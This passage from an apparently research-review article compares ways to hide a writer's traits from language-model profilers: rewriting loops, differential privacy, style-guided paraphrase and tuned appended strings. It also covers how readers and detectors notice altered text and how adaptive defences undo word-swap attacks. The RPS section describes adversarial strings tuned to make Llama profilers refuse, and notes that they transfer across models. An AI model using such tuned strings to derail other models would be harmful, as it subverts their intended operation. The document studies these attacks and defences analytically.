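The method in the last column adds a string to the post without changing any of its words, and accuracy falls almost to zero. But the string only stops one particular program from answering. The text still reveals as much as before to a person, or to a program that deletes the string, so this result is a weak counterexample to the idea that small changes rarely protect against profiling. If the operator guessed at random whenever the model refused, 14.1% of the guesses on the Llama model would be right.

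The string's effect also depends on the profiler. Strings tuned on one Llama model worked on others too, and a string tuned on three Llama models together worked on two newer ones outside the tuning set. This shows transfer within one family of models. Qwen2.5 7B sometimes refused and then gave an answer anyway, so the researchers instead tuned strings to push it towards a wrong value, which lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. They could not tune strings on GPT-4o or Gemini, the strongest profilers in the test.

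The string's effect on meaning also looks misleadingly small. On a separate set of single synthetic comments, texts with appended strings had an embedding similarity of about 0.98 to the originals. In the published example, however, the string is a long run of word fragments and programming terms that looks like a fault, and any reader would notice it. Embedding similarity measures soundness, so it doesn't capture this failure of sensibleness.

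TRACE hides the clues, so it is the better test of whether small, targeted changes can protect a writer. Its results depend on the texts. On SynthPAI, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by eight points more than the plain loop did. On the single comments, with GPT-4o as both rewriter and profiler, the profiler's accuracy was slightly higher after TRACE (26.7%) than after the plain loop (25.7%).

When the weaker GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, TRACE's better targeting gave more protection than the plain loop but lost more meaning. Accuracy in the main results was 28.4% for TRACE and 39.1% for the plain loop, and their utility scores were 80.8 and 91.7 out of 100. The paper's comparison of utility and privacy gives a different impression because it lists those accuracies next to the utility scores for GPT-4o's rewrites, which were similar, at 86.7 for TRACE and 88.3 for the plain loop.

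The paper does not report what share of words TRACE changes, but one published example allows a rough count. A man from Montreal recalls his teenage love of James Bond films and calls himself a "bloke". To hide his gender, TRACE replaced or removed 34 of his 85 words. "Bloke" became "a person", but Bond, Sean Connery, Montreal and the gadgets also disappeared. The last sentence now expresses fondness for "timeless movies". The profiler's guess changed from male to female, although with only two options the wrong guess could easily be chance.

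This doesn't prove that targeting fails. A person might have hidden the writer's gender by replacing "bloke" and leaving most of the rest. But an automatic rewriter has to remove every clue the profiler lists, and here that included an interest in Bond, which the profiler had treated as a sign of a male writer. If a profiler uses stereotypes, a rewriter that relies on its explanations will delete mentions of people's interests along with clues to their traits.

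### Calibrated randomness and style-guided paraphrase

The loop deals mainly with traits that a text reveals through its content. Other rewriters aim at style, and some of them use differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that limits how much any output can reveal about its input. A rewriting program M satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for any two texts x and x′ and any output z,

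P(M(x) = z) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) = z)

With a small ε, any output would be almost as likely from one text as from another, so it would reveal little about the original. The program achieves this by choosing words partly at random, and a smaller ε requires more randomness. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on the input and could not carry the writer's message.

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares such a program with a new method that adds no calibrated noise. In the new method, a language model reads five samples of a writer's texts and describes their tone, vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation. It then rewrites a new text to suppress those habits while keeping the content. The comparison tested protection against authorship attribution, not profiling.

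One collection contained 15,070 blog posts by ten authors. The table shows the classifier's F1 score for identifying the author, the rewrite's embedding similarity to the original, and perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and is high for garbled text.

| Version | Author F1 | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 1.00 | 41 |
| Differentially private, ε = 25 | 7.1 | 0.59 | 8,770 |
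| Differentially private, ε = 100 | 58.1 | 0.81 | 928 |
| Style-guided, Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0 | 0.70 | 42 |
| Style-guided, MiniCPM3 4B | 49.5 | 0.82 | 62 |

The budget of 25 gave the strongest protection but made the text nearly unreadable. Even at that budget, the formal guarantee was weak, because it allowed an output to be about 72 billion (e²⁵) times as likely from one text as from another. The protection in this test therefore came from the damage to the text, not from the mathematical guarantee.

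MiniCPM's style-guided rewrites and the private rewrites at ε = 100 had about the same embedding similarity, but the style-guided ones lowered the author's F1 score by about nine points more and read much more naturally. With Llama, the F1 score dropped further, and similarity was lower too.

Khan and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a relative gain:

γ = S_p / S_o − A_p / A_o

S is the similarity and A the author F1 score, with p for the altered text and o for the original. For the Llama rewrites, γ is 0.70 − 26.0/66.5, or about 0.31. For the private rewrites at ε = 25, it is 0.59 − 7.1/66.5, or about 0.48, so they score higher even though they are nearly unreadable. A second version of the formula averages similarity with a fluency score, which reverses the order, with 0.44 for the style-guided rewrites and 0.19 for the private ones.

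An example in the paper shows how much content a rewrite can remove. A blogger wrote about an article on human stupidity, continued an earlier discussion, and asked readers for new blog designs and colour schemes. The private program with ε = 100 returned only one sentence, about looking for new designs, and the classifier no longer identified the author. The style-guided version also avoided attribution but kept the discussion, although it changed "human stupidity" to "human behavior patterns".

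This example is not typical of that budget, since the classifier still identified most authors correctly at ε = 100. In the published excerpt, a paraphraser without the privacy guarantee returned the same sentence, but the classifier identified the author. This one result is therefore weak evidence that the randomness hid the author.

It is also unclear how much the style profile adds. Khan and colleagues tried telling the model to write neutrally, without describing the writer's habits. On the blog posts, this lowered the F1 score to 24.1, slightly below the full method's score, and the rewrites were about as similar to the originals. On 3,959 short Google reviews by nine people, the full method lowered the score to 20.8 and the neutral instruction to 22.6, but the neutral rewrites were closer to the originals. An ordinary paraphrase protected writers less than either method, with scores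 of 36.6 on the blog posts and 29.4 on the reviews.

Khan and colleagues also tested an opponent who knows the method and retrains the classifier on altered texts. On the Google reviews, the classifier's F1 score was about 77 on the originals. The classifier trained only on original reviews scored 21 on the rewrites, and the retrained one scored 35. Retraining thus recovered a quarter of the lost F1 score, and the rewrites still hid most of what the classifier had used.

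### Learning the balance, or chaining tools

A rewriting model can also learn the trade-off during training. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a text, a formula scores each one, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. The score is a weighted sum:

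R(y) = λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + … + λ₅r₅(y), with the weights adding up to 1

The five parts reward similar meaning to the original (measured by BERTScore), similar length, correct output format, removal of names and places, and a suitable style. For a text in an unusual style, the last part favours versions closer to the collection's common style. The weights were the same for every writer.

On Twitter posts, the gender classifier's F1 score was 0.36 for these rewrites and between 0.50 and 0.60 for three other methods, including a differentially private one. BERTScore was 0.89. The protection figures do not show what a real profiler would achieve. According to the paper, the researchers trained the classifiers on rewritten texts and tested them on the originals, whereas a real profiler would learn from other people's unaltered texts and then classify the rewritten one. The paper also gives no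 gender score for unaltered tweets, so readers cannot calculate how much the rewrites lowered it.

The published example also raises doubts about the meaning score. A reviewer describes a quiet neighbourhood bar in Old Metairie, a suburb of New Orleans, where people who miss their "nasty days" at a rougher bar can enjoy a clean version of one. In the rewrite, the suburb becomes the "Oakwood district" and the bar a "secluded residential outpost". People now come because they yearn for refinement, which changes their motive and loses the joke. The rewrite also invents a place name, which the instructions in Staab and colleagues' loop forbid. A false location may protect the writer, but it makes the review useless to anyone looking for the bar.

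Dilworth (2026), in *Occluded Oculus*, chained ordinary tools instead. One component translated a text from English to Spanish, then German, then back to English. Another paraphrased it line by line, and a third had a language model rewrite it in the voice of a random invented person. The fourth changed individual characters, mostly by adding invisible ones and substituting look-alike letters. Dilworth applied all 15 combinations of these components to *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* by Eric Hughes and used a classifier to predict which of three authors had written each result.

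The classifier named another author for all eight versions with character changes but still named Hughes for all seven without them, even the one that had gone through translation, paraphrase and imitation. Dilworth acknowledges that routine text cleaning could undo the character changes.

The test was unusually hard, so the seven failures do not show that rewriting is useless. The classifier compared the rates of the 100 most common words, and its eight known texts included the original manifesto. Every rewrite without character changes was closest to that original. The imitation alone moved furthest from it. With the original excluded, the imitation was almost equally close to its nearest text by Hughes (a distance of 1.310) and its nearest text by Timothy May (1.316). Adding translation to the imitation brought the result closer to the original, so the extra step did not add protection.

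Dilworth did not measure how much meaning the paraphrasing tool preserved, but it clearly lost some. The tool replaced certain sentences with repetitions of a telephone number, and Dilworth kept these in the test.

### The methods side by side

The table below shows one setting for each method. None of the papers gives the share of words changed, so the second column relies on published examples or other evidence. A dagger marks protection figures that cannot be compared with the percentages of traits inferred, because they come from authorship attribution or lack a baseline. The percentages come from different texts and profilers. In the meaning column, only two pairs of rows are comparable: Azure with adversarial anonymisation, and style-guided paraphrase with differentially private rewriting.

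| Method | Share of text changed | Protection | Meaning kept | Profiler tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure masking | No figure; less than the loop by word overlap | Traits inferred: 86.7% to 66.3% | Readers' rating 0.47 of 1, on other texts | GPT-4 |
| Adversarial anonymisation, GPT-4, three rounds | No figure; 24% of words in one example | Traits inferred: 86.7% to 45.3% | Readers' rating 0.67 of 1, on other texts | GPT-4 |
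| TRACE, rewriting by GPT-4o | No figure; 40% of words in one example | Traits inferred: 71.2% to 26.7% | Language-model judge: 87 of 100 | GPT-4o |
| Appended string (RPS) | None of the writer's words, but adds visible gibberish | Traits inferred: 53.7% to 1.7%, mostly through refusals | Embedding similarity 0.98 | Llama 2 7B, the model used for tuning |
| Style-guided paraphrase, Llama | No figure; few phrases in common with the original | Author F1: 66.5 to 26.0 † | Embedding similarity 0.70 | Classifier choosing among ten authors |
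| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 25 | No figure; few phrases in common with the original | Author F1: 66.5 to 7.1 † | Embedding similarity 0.59, nearly unreadable | Classifier choosing among ten authors |
| Reinforcement-learned rewriting | No figure | Gender F1: 0.36, no baseline † | BERTScore 0.89 | Classifier trained on rewrites and tested on originals |
| Translation, paraphrase and imitation | No figure | Author still named † | No measurement | Classifier using 100 common words, on one text |

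## Is a smaller change harder to notice?

Author obfuscation also requires sensibleness, meaning that nobody should suspect tampering. Smaller changes are safer only if the edits are equally good. Replacing "revise" with "overhaul", as a thesaurus might suggest, changes only one of the ten words in the invented post, but most readers would find "my mum's making me overhaul before footy" odd. The last version in the invented anonymisation loop, "Ugh, I have things to do before the game on Saturday", replaces six of the ten words and looks like an ordinary post.

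Whether anyone notices an alteration also depends on who is looking and what they have to compare it with:

- A reader who sees only the altered text can judge only whether it looks odd. Most of a writer's audience is in this position.
- A reader who also has the original, perhaps from an archive or because someone quoted it, can find any visible edit by comparison.
- Software that scores fluency measures how well each word fits its context, so "overhaul" would stand out.
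- Software that flags AI-written text looks for the habits of language models. It may react to a fluent rewrite that every other observer would accept.

An edit that one observer misses can be obvious to another. For example, even a reader who has the original misses letters replaced with look-alikes, but software finds them immediately.

### A few bad edits against many good ones

Suppose a reader who sees only the altered text notices each edit with probability p. The chance that they notice at least one of k edits is

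1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.1, as it might be for clumsy swaps, three edits give the text away 27% of the time and ten edits 65% of the time. If p is 0.005, as it might be for words that fit their context well, fifty edits give it away only 22% of the time. About 63 of these edits would carry the same risk as three clumsy ones. Adding edits always raises the risk, but their quality can matter far more than their number.

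The formula assumes that noticing one edit is independent of noticing another, which isn't quite true. Some readers read more closely than others. If half of them notice each clumsy swap with probability 0.2 and the other half never notice any, the average is still 0.1, but the chance that a reader notices at least one of ten swaps is 45%, not 65%. Edits can also clash with each other. A formal word and a slang word may each go unnoticed alone but look odd in the same sentence, which makes the real risk higher than the formula's estimate.

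### What readers notice in word swaps

The largest test of word swaps on readers is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They used nine automatic methods, including TextFooler, to alter short film and business reviews until a classifier misjudged whether the review was positive. They then drew 3,168 altered texts from the results and showed samples to 378 adults. The questionnaire had three parts:

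1. Each participant saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, one at a time. They judged whether a computer had altered each text and, if they thought so, picked out the words they suspected.
2. They saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and picked out that many.
3. They saw the same four texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived.

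Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%, depending on the method. In the texts they suspected, participants identified 45.3% of the altered words. When they knew the number of changes, they identified 52.4%.

Some of the suspicion had nothing to do with the edits, since readers also suspected more than a fifth of the originals. If that background suspicion applied equally to the altered texts and was independent of the edits, the edits themselves gave away a share q of the texts, where

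1 − (1 − 0.214)(1 − q) = 0.603

This makes q about 0.5. In a 30-word text with six altered words, readers would then notice each altered word with a probability of about 0.11, close to the value for clumsy swaps above.

Readers became more suspicious as the share of altered words rose, but they did not identify a larger share of those words. This fits the formula. If p stays the same, a reader is more likely to find at least one edit when there are more of them, but still finds the same proportion.

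Texts with more changes were also less clear, and clarity strongly affected suspicion. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear", which is close to the rate for original texts (21.4%).

Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammar errors do not make a text more suspicious. This is doubtful because the questionnaire asked whether a text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" in the published figures may mean that participants thought the text was grammatical. If so, they suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought correct, and the conclusion should be reversed.

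The comparison with originals in the third part showed that clear texts did not always keep the original meaning. The method CLARE produced some of the clearest texts, rated 2.88 out of 4 on average, but scored only 1.7 for preserving the meaning. Readers would find little wrong with such a text unless they could compare it with the original and see that the message had changed.

In a smaller study, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to replace words in film reviews until a classifier labelled them differently. Other people then rated how natural the results looked, and most comparisons found no reliable difference between the human versions and those of four algorithms. Naturalness fell as the share of replaced words rose, but the correlation was −0.31, so that share accounted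 for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings. Emmery and colleagues' six raters also spotted TextFooler's edits more often than masked BERT's, even though masked BERT changed more words.

These results are a limited guide to profiling. Dyrmishi and colleagues used reviews of at most 50 words and told participants in the questionnaire that a program might have replaced words, so participants were looking for swaps. All nine methods date from 2018 to 2021 and replace words using thesauri, word vectors or small language models such as BERT. None writes as fluently as a current model.

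### What readers notice in fluent revisions

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on text from more recent models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 3, a small open model, each revised six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 under four instructions. The 48 revised posts were on average about 42% longer than the originals. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three revised versions of other posts for trustworthiness and transparency, then judged whether a person had written each one without AI.

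Participants were right in 49.1% of their 856 judgements. They recognised 67.3% of the original posts as human-written but only 43.0% of the revised posts as AI-altered. Joos and colleagues conclude that readers could not reliably detect the revisions, which is true of any single post. But the accuracy figure understates how well readers noticed the revisions, because it counts "don't know" as an error and three-quarters of the posts were revised. Participants suspected AI in revised posts nearly twice as often as in originals (43.0% against 22.4%).

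That background rate is almost the same as the 21.4% in the word-swap study. The same correction suggests that the revisions themselves gave away about 27% of the posts, compared with about half of the texts with swapped words. This comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and asked slightly different questions, but it is still striking, since the revisions changed far more of each post than swapping a few words would.

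According to Joos and colleagues, a revised post's similarity in meaning to its original, measured with embeddings, had no effect on whether readers spotted the revision. But their counts of length, punctuation and layout suggest that smaller changes to these features were harder to notice. The instruction "Refine this post" changed these features least, and readers spotted its results least often, at 38.7%. Asking the model to add a new idea changed them most, and readers spotted 48.6% of those posts. Claude changed these features more than Gemma did, and readers spotted 48.9% of Claude's revisions and 37.2% of Gemma's, although Claude's stayed closer to the originals in meaning. With only two models and four instructions, the study can't show whether readers were reacting to the amount of visible change or to each model's style.

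The participants knew they were looking for AI when they made these judgements. Someone scrolling through a feed would have less reason to look for it, so they would probably notice less.

Readers do no better with text that a model wrote from scratch. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts, some of them written by models from six families, and found that people could not tell the machine-written news from the human-written news.

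### Software that scores fluency

Software can measure oddness more consistently than a reader can. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested whether an opponent could recognise texts altered by an authorship-obfuscation tool. One of their three tools simplified sentences and swapped in synonyms. Another, the 2016 system by Karadzhov's team, moved a text towards an average style. The third searched for word replacements that would mislead an attribution program.

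Their detector relies on smoothness, which is how likely a language model considers each word in its context. GPT-2 estimates this from the preceding words:

p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

BERT predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. After "my mum's making me", a model might rank "study" among its top few guesses and "overhaul" several thousand places down. A text is smoother if more of its words are likely. The researchers summarised the probabilities or ranks for a whole document, either as the share of words in each range or as a plotted curve. They trained a classifier on these summaries to separate original documents from altered ones. The detector therefore needs examples of altered text, but not the original version of the document it is checking.

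One study tested 160 combinations of language model, summary and classifier on four collections of academic writing and blog posts. The best combination for each collection reached F1 scores of 0.92, 0.95, 0.77 and 0.83, or 0.87 on average.

In the academic texts, every document the software flagged had been altered (precision 1.00), and it flagged 85% of the altered documents (recall 0.85). These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 160 combinations for each collection. On average, half of the combinations scored above 0.72.

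The results also suggest that, with these tools, altered texts that mislead an attribution program are easier to detect. The highest detection scores were 0.95 and 0.83 on the two collections that contained only such texts, and 0.92 and 0.77 on the two that contained every altered text. Mahmood and colleagues had expected this, because a text probably has to change more, and so lose more smoothness, before it misleads the program. The evidence is thin for the academic texts, where the test set had only 30 altered texts that had misled the program.

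A detector of this kind is less useful when altered texts are rare. In the test on all the altered blog posts, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.71. The test included 277 altered posts and 1,900 originals, so the detector wrongly flagged about 35 originals, or just under 2%. If only one post in a thousand were altered, the same software would flag about 19 posts per thousand checked, and fewer than one of them would be altered.

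A current language model chooses likely words, so its rewrites wouldn't lose smoothness in this way. But a fluent rewrite can still differ measurably from ordinary writing. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite short personal stories to make a lie-detection program misjudge them. The instructions were to write natural, grammatical text with the same meaning and about the same length. Two simple classifiers then learned to tell originals from rewrites using 30 features, such as the number of sentences, readability and the proportion of verbs.

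The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on stories outside their training data. Their AUC was about 0.9, which means that, given one random original and one random rewrite, they would score the rewrite as more likely to be altered about 90% of the time. Llama changed most of the features more than people did, but Pfründer and colleagues pooled both kinds of rewrite in this test, so it doesn't show whether the larger changes were easier to recognise.

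### How often software flags a person's revised text

Programs that detect AI-written text have become very accurate when a model wrote the whole text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested both current models and trained detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each found 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

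Revised text is a harder case. In a sample of 860 documents, the six best models recognised AI prose in 77% to 81% of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the wording. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest revisions in their data changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on this category. How much revised text software should flag therefore depends on how AI prose is defined.

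Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, measured how often commercial detectors flag people's own writing after a model revises it. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published research abstracts, then ran the original and revised versions through Pangram and GPTZero.

| Abstracts published in | Detector | Originals flagged | Revised versions flagged |
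|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0% | 64% |
| 2013–2015 | GPTZero | 0% | 38% |
| 2023–2025 | Pangram | 15% | 80% |
| 2023–2025 | GPTZero | 9% | 49% |

The older originals predate chatbots, so the zeros are good evidence that these detectors rarely flag human writing of this kind as AI. Some of the recent abstracts may already have been written with AI help, so the 9% and 15% are not necessarily errors. Karr and colleagues did not limit Gemini to correcting grammar, and lighter editing might lead to fewer flags.

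GPTZero and Pangram often disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written.

### Does a lighter revision escape the flag?

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human-written texts to different degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major". They also asked the models to change a set share of the words, from 1% to 75%. After removing versions whose meaning had changed too much, they ran about 14,700 polished texts through twelve detectors.

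Depending on the detector, 10% to 75% of the texts that GPT-4o had minimally polished were flagged as AI-written. In one of these texts, a blog post, GPT-4o had mainly added commas and capital letters. The detector GLTR flagged 7% of the unpolished texts, but 27% of the texts in which GPT-4o was supposed to change only 1% of the words.

Larger revisions often made little difference to detection. RoBERTa-large flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when models were asked to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when they were asked to change 75%. The models did not follow these instructions exactly, so the actual revisions differed less in size than the requested percentages did. When Saha and Feizi asked GPT-4o to change 75% of the words, the edit distance from the originals was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.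 That was still many times larger than the 0.02 at the 1% setting.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that the strongest detectors could rank peer reviews by how heavily a language model had edited them, although lightly edited reviews remained hard to detect. So a smaller revision can be harder for good software to notice, but this depends on the detector. Some older ones hardly distinguish changing a few commas from rewriting the text.

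*MixDetect* (2026) helps explain why a single measure of size isn't enough. It describes AI editing by its scope, which is how much of the text the model edited, and its intensity, which is how strongly it edited those parts. The overall magnitude is the product of the two:

magnitude = scope × intensity

A model that completely rewrites one sentence in ten (0.1 × 1) and a model that lightly edits a whole post (1 × 0.1) get the same score, but a reader would see one strange sentence in the first post and a slightly uniform tone in the second. MixDetect's estimate of magnitude rises when a model edits a text further and hardly moves when one person edits another's writing. It therefore measures the model's influence rather than the distance between the altered text and the original. Rewriting a whole post by hand would change more words than a light AI polish does, but raise the estimate less.

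This influence is recognisable partly because models revise in similar ways. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. When asked simply to improve a story, all three models changed 13 features of style in the same direction. Their rewrites used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, with fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and function words. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% on average but did not change their direction.

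*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no uniform trace of editing, though it did find giveaway words in edited text, with "notably" appearing 27 times as often as in human writing. The tasks may explain why van Nuenen's results differ, since those models rewrote entire stories.

Unaltered text can also trigger a flag. *Style as a Confound* (2026) studied academic writing by non-native English speakers, and two of the simpler detectors it tested flagged more than 99% of the texts before any editing. Scores from several others shifted when people, not models, polished the writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested commercial detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled these essays "AI", but counting "mixed" as AI use produced considerably more false alarms.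 "Mixed" is also the label that would best describe a person's own post after a revision.

### The limit on any detector

There is a mathematical limit on how well any software can tell altered texts from unaltered ones. Let H be the distribution of unaltered texts, which gives the probability of every possible text, and M the distribution of altered texts. Their total variation distance, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event E:

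TV(H, M) = max over E of | P(text from H is in E) − P(text from M is in E) |

An event here can be any property of a text, such as containing the word "notably". If 2% of unaltered posts and 27% of altered posts contained that word, the distance would be at least 0.25. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common.

Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that for any detector D, in the form that *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives,

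AUROC(D) ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the same measure as AUC in the test on rewritten stories. The formula holds because a detector that wrongly flags a share x of the unaltered texts can catch at most x + TV of the altered ones, and never more than all of them. The first limit follows from the definition of TV as the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the share of false alarms, so it can't exceed the area under the smaller of x + TV and 1 for x from 0 to 1, which is the right-hand side of the formula.

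At a distance of 0, no detector can beat guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The limit rises to about 0.6 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.88 at 0.5. The formula also gives the minimum distance needed to reach a given AUC. Pfründer and colleagues got an AUC of about 0.89 from one of their simple classifiers, so the distance between original and rewritten stories must have been at least about 0.53.

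The size of the change does not appear in this formula. Suppose everyone on a forum swapped posts at random, so that each writer published somebody else's text. Every writer's text would change almost completely, but the forum would contain exactly the same posts as before. The distance would therefore be 0, and no detector that looked only at the posts could tell the difference. If everyone instead added the same invisible character to their own post, each text would change by one character, but the distance would be close to 1, because almost no unaltered post contains that character. How well the best possible detector works depends on whether writers who alter nothing also produce texts like the altered ones.

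The limit applies to one text at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows as the detector sees more texts from the same source. For n independent texts, it can be as large as 1 − (1 − TV)ⁿ, where TV is the distance for one text. A distance of 0.1 for one post could reach 0.65 for ten.

### Does looking AI-written still arouse suspicion?

A post that looks AI-revised does not necessarily harm its writer, because many people now revise their posts with a model for ordinary reasons. Studies of trust suggest that readers' reactions depend on what they expect. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles that were all written by humans. Participants who believed the set mixed human and AI writing had less trust in the profiles they suspected were AI-written, which Jakesch's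 team called the Replicant Effect. Participants who believed AI had written every profile did not show this effect.

If so, suspicion should fade only once readers assume that nearly everyone uses AI, and most places are still mixed. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as one such place, where a reader can suspect any book and has no way to check. In admissions, AI-written essays carry a penalty even though they are common, according to the title of the study that tested the detectors' "mixed" labels. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers of research summaries who were unsure who wrote them stopped judging the science and started looking for signs of AI, such as the word "delve". Disclosure raised trust in that study, probably because the participants were machine-learning experts, many of whom favoured it. Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure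 of AI Authorship* (2025) judged the writer more harshly as the disclosed share of AI writing rose.

AI revision made no difference to average trust in the unlabelled LinkedIn-style posts. Revised posts scored 0.016 points higher than originals on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error. Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the revised ones lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.18). Readers like these might also be less sympathetic to an AI-revised post on a support forum, although nobody has tested that directly.

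The operator of a profiler can learn little from an AI flag about why a writer used a model. Suppose a model polished 200 of 1,000 posts for ordinary reasons and rewrote five others to hide the writer's traits. If software flagged 80% of each group and nothing else, it would flag 164 posts, and only four of them, about 2%, would be attempts to avoid profiling. Clumsy word swaps are much rarer in ordinary writing, so the operator could learn more from a phrase like "making me overhaul", even though only one word was changed.

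## Does the protection last when the profiler adapts or has many texts?

An alteration that misleads a profiler on the day of posting may stop working later, because the writer usually alters a text once, while the profiler's operator can keep working on it. A profiler is adaptive if its operator expects altered text and has cleaned the input or retrained the profiler to handle it. Even an operator who does neither may have hundreds of posts from the same account to read together.

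### Leaving the edits out

The simplest adaptation exploits the fact that attack methods change as little as possible. BERT-Attack, a word-swapping method, alters at most 16% of a text's words and sometimes about 1%, so most of the original evidence is still there. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, use this in a defence they call Sample Shielding:

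1. Draw 100 random samples of the text, each with 30% of its words (or of its sentences).
2. Classify each sample separately.
3. Give the text the label that wins the most votes.

Suppose the ordinary words in a long post add 2.5 to a linear profiler's "teenager" score, and the writer plants one word worth −3. The post scores −0.5, so the profiler labels the writer an adult. Now suppose the profiler instead scores 100 random samples, each containing 30% of the words, and takes a majority vote. The ordinary words add about 0.75 to each sample, but the planted word appears in only about 30 of them. The other 70 or so score positive, so the vote is "teenager" and the protection fails. If the writer had rewritten the whole post so that the same −0.5 was spread evenly over all the words, nearly every sample would score about −0.15 and the vote would still be "adult".

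Rusert and Srinivasan tested the defence on film reviews, business reviews and news items, using three classifiers and four attack methods. The attacks usually succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without the defence and 13% to 36% with it. For example, TextFooler cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 91% to 1%, and voting on sampled sentences brought it back to 78%. The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most about seven percentage points.

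Knowing about the defence did not help the attackers. In a second test, they ran Sample Shielding on their own copy of the classifier and tuned their texts against it. On film reviews, 78% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT worked on the attacker's copy, but only 6% still worked when the real classifier drew fresh samples. TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so it probably stopped on samples that happened to favour the attack.

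Sampling works poorly on short texts. A 30% sample of the invented post about revision would contain three words. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) tested Sample Shielding on film-review sentences of about nine words. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 92.4% to 76.8%, and the classifier withstood hardly any more of TextFooler's attacks than before. An operator would gain more from sampling a long posting history than from sampling a single post.

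### Cleaning the text first

Gupta and colleagues' own defence, ATINTER, rewrites a text before the classifier reads it. They ran TextFooler on a set of training texts and saved every intermediate version along with the final one. They then trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to recover the original from any of these versions and to return unaltered texts unchanged.

With the ATINTER defence, the share of film-review sentences that a BERT classifier still labelled correctly under attack from TextFooler rose from 4.8% to 24.0%. On news items, which average 44 words, it rose from 18.2% to 73.0%. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than half a percentage point in both cases. TextFooler could query the defended classifier without limit in these tests. Few writers can do that with a real profiler, so their edits would probably work less well.

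ATINTER had learned only from TextFooler's swaps, but it also helped somewhat against misspellings. It did almost nothing against BAE, which picks replacements that BERT considers likely in the context and so leaves a cleaning program little to correct. On the film-review sentences, the classifier withstood 33.9% of BAE's attacks without ATINTER and 34.2% with it. Larger rewriting models gave more protection, with the share of attacks withstood, averaged over all five methods, rising from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter T5 to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Both models are small by current standards.

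Later defences often use a general-purpose language model to clean the text. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) proposes simply instructing the model to do this, and *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) describes an agent that cleans each text before another model classifies it. DiffuseDef, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes, changes the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the words. It adds random noise to that representation, removes the noise in several steps and combines the results.

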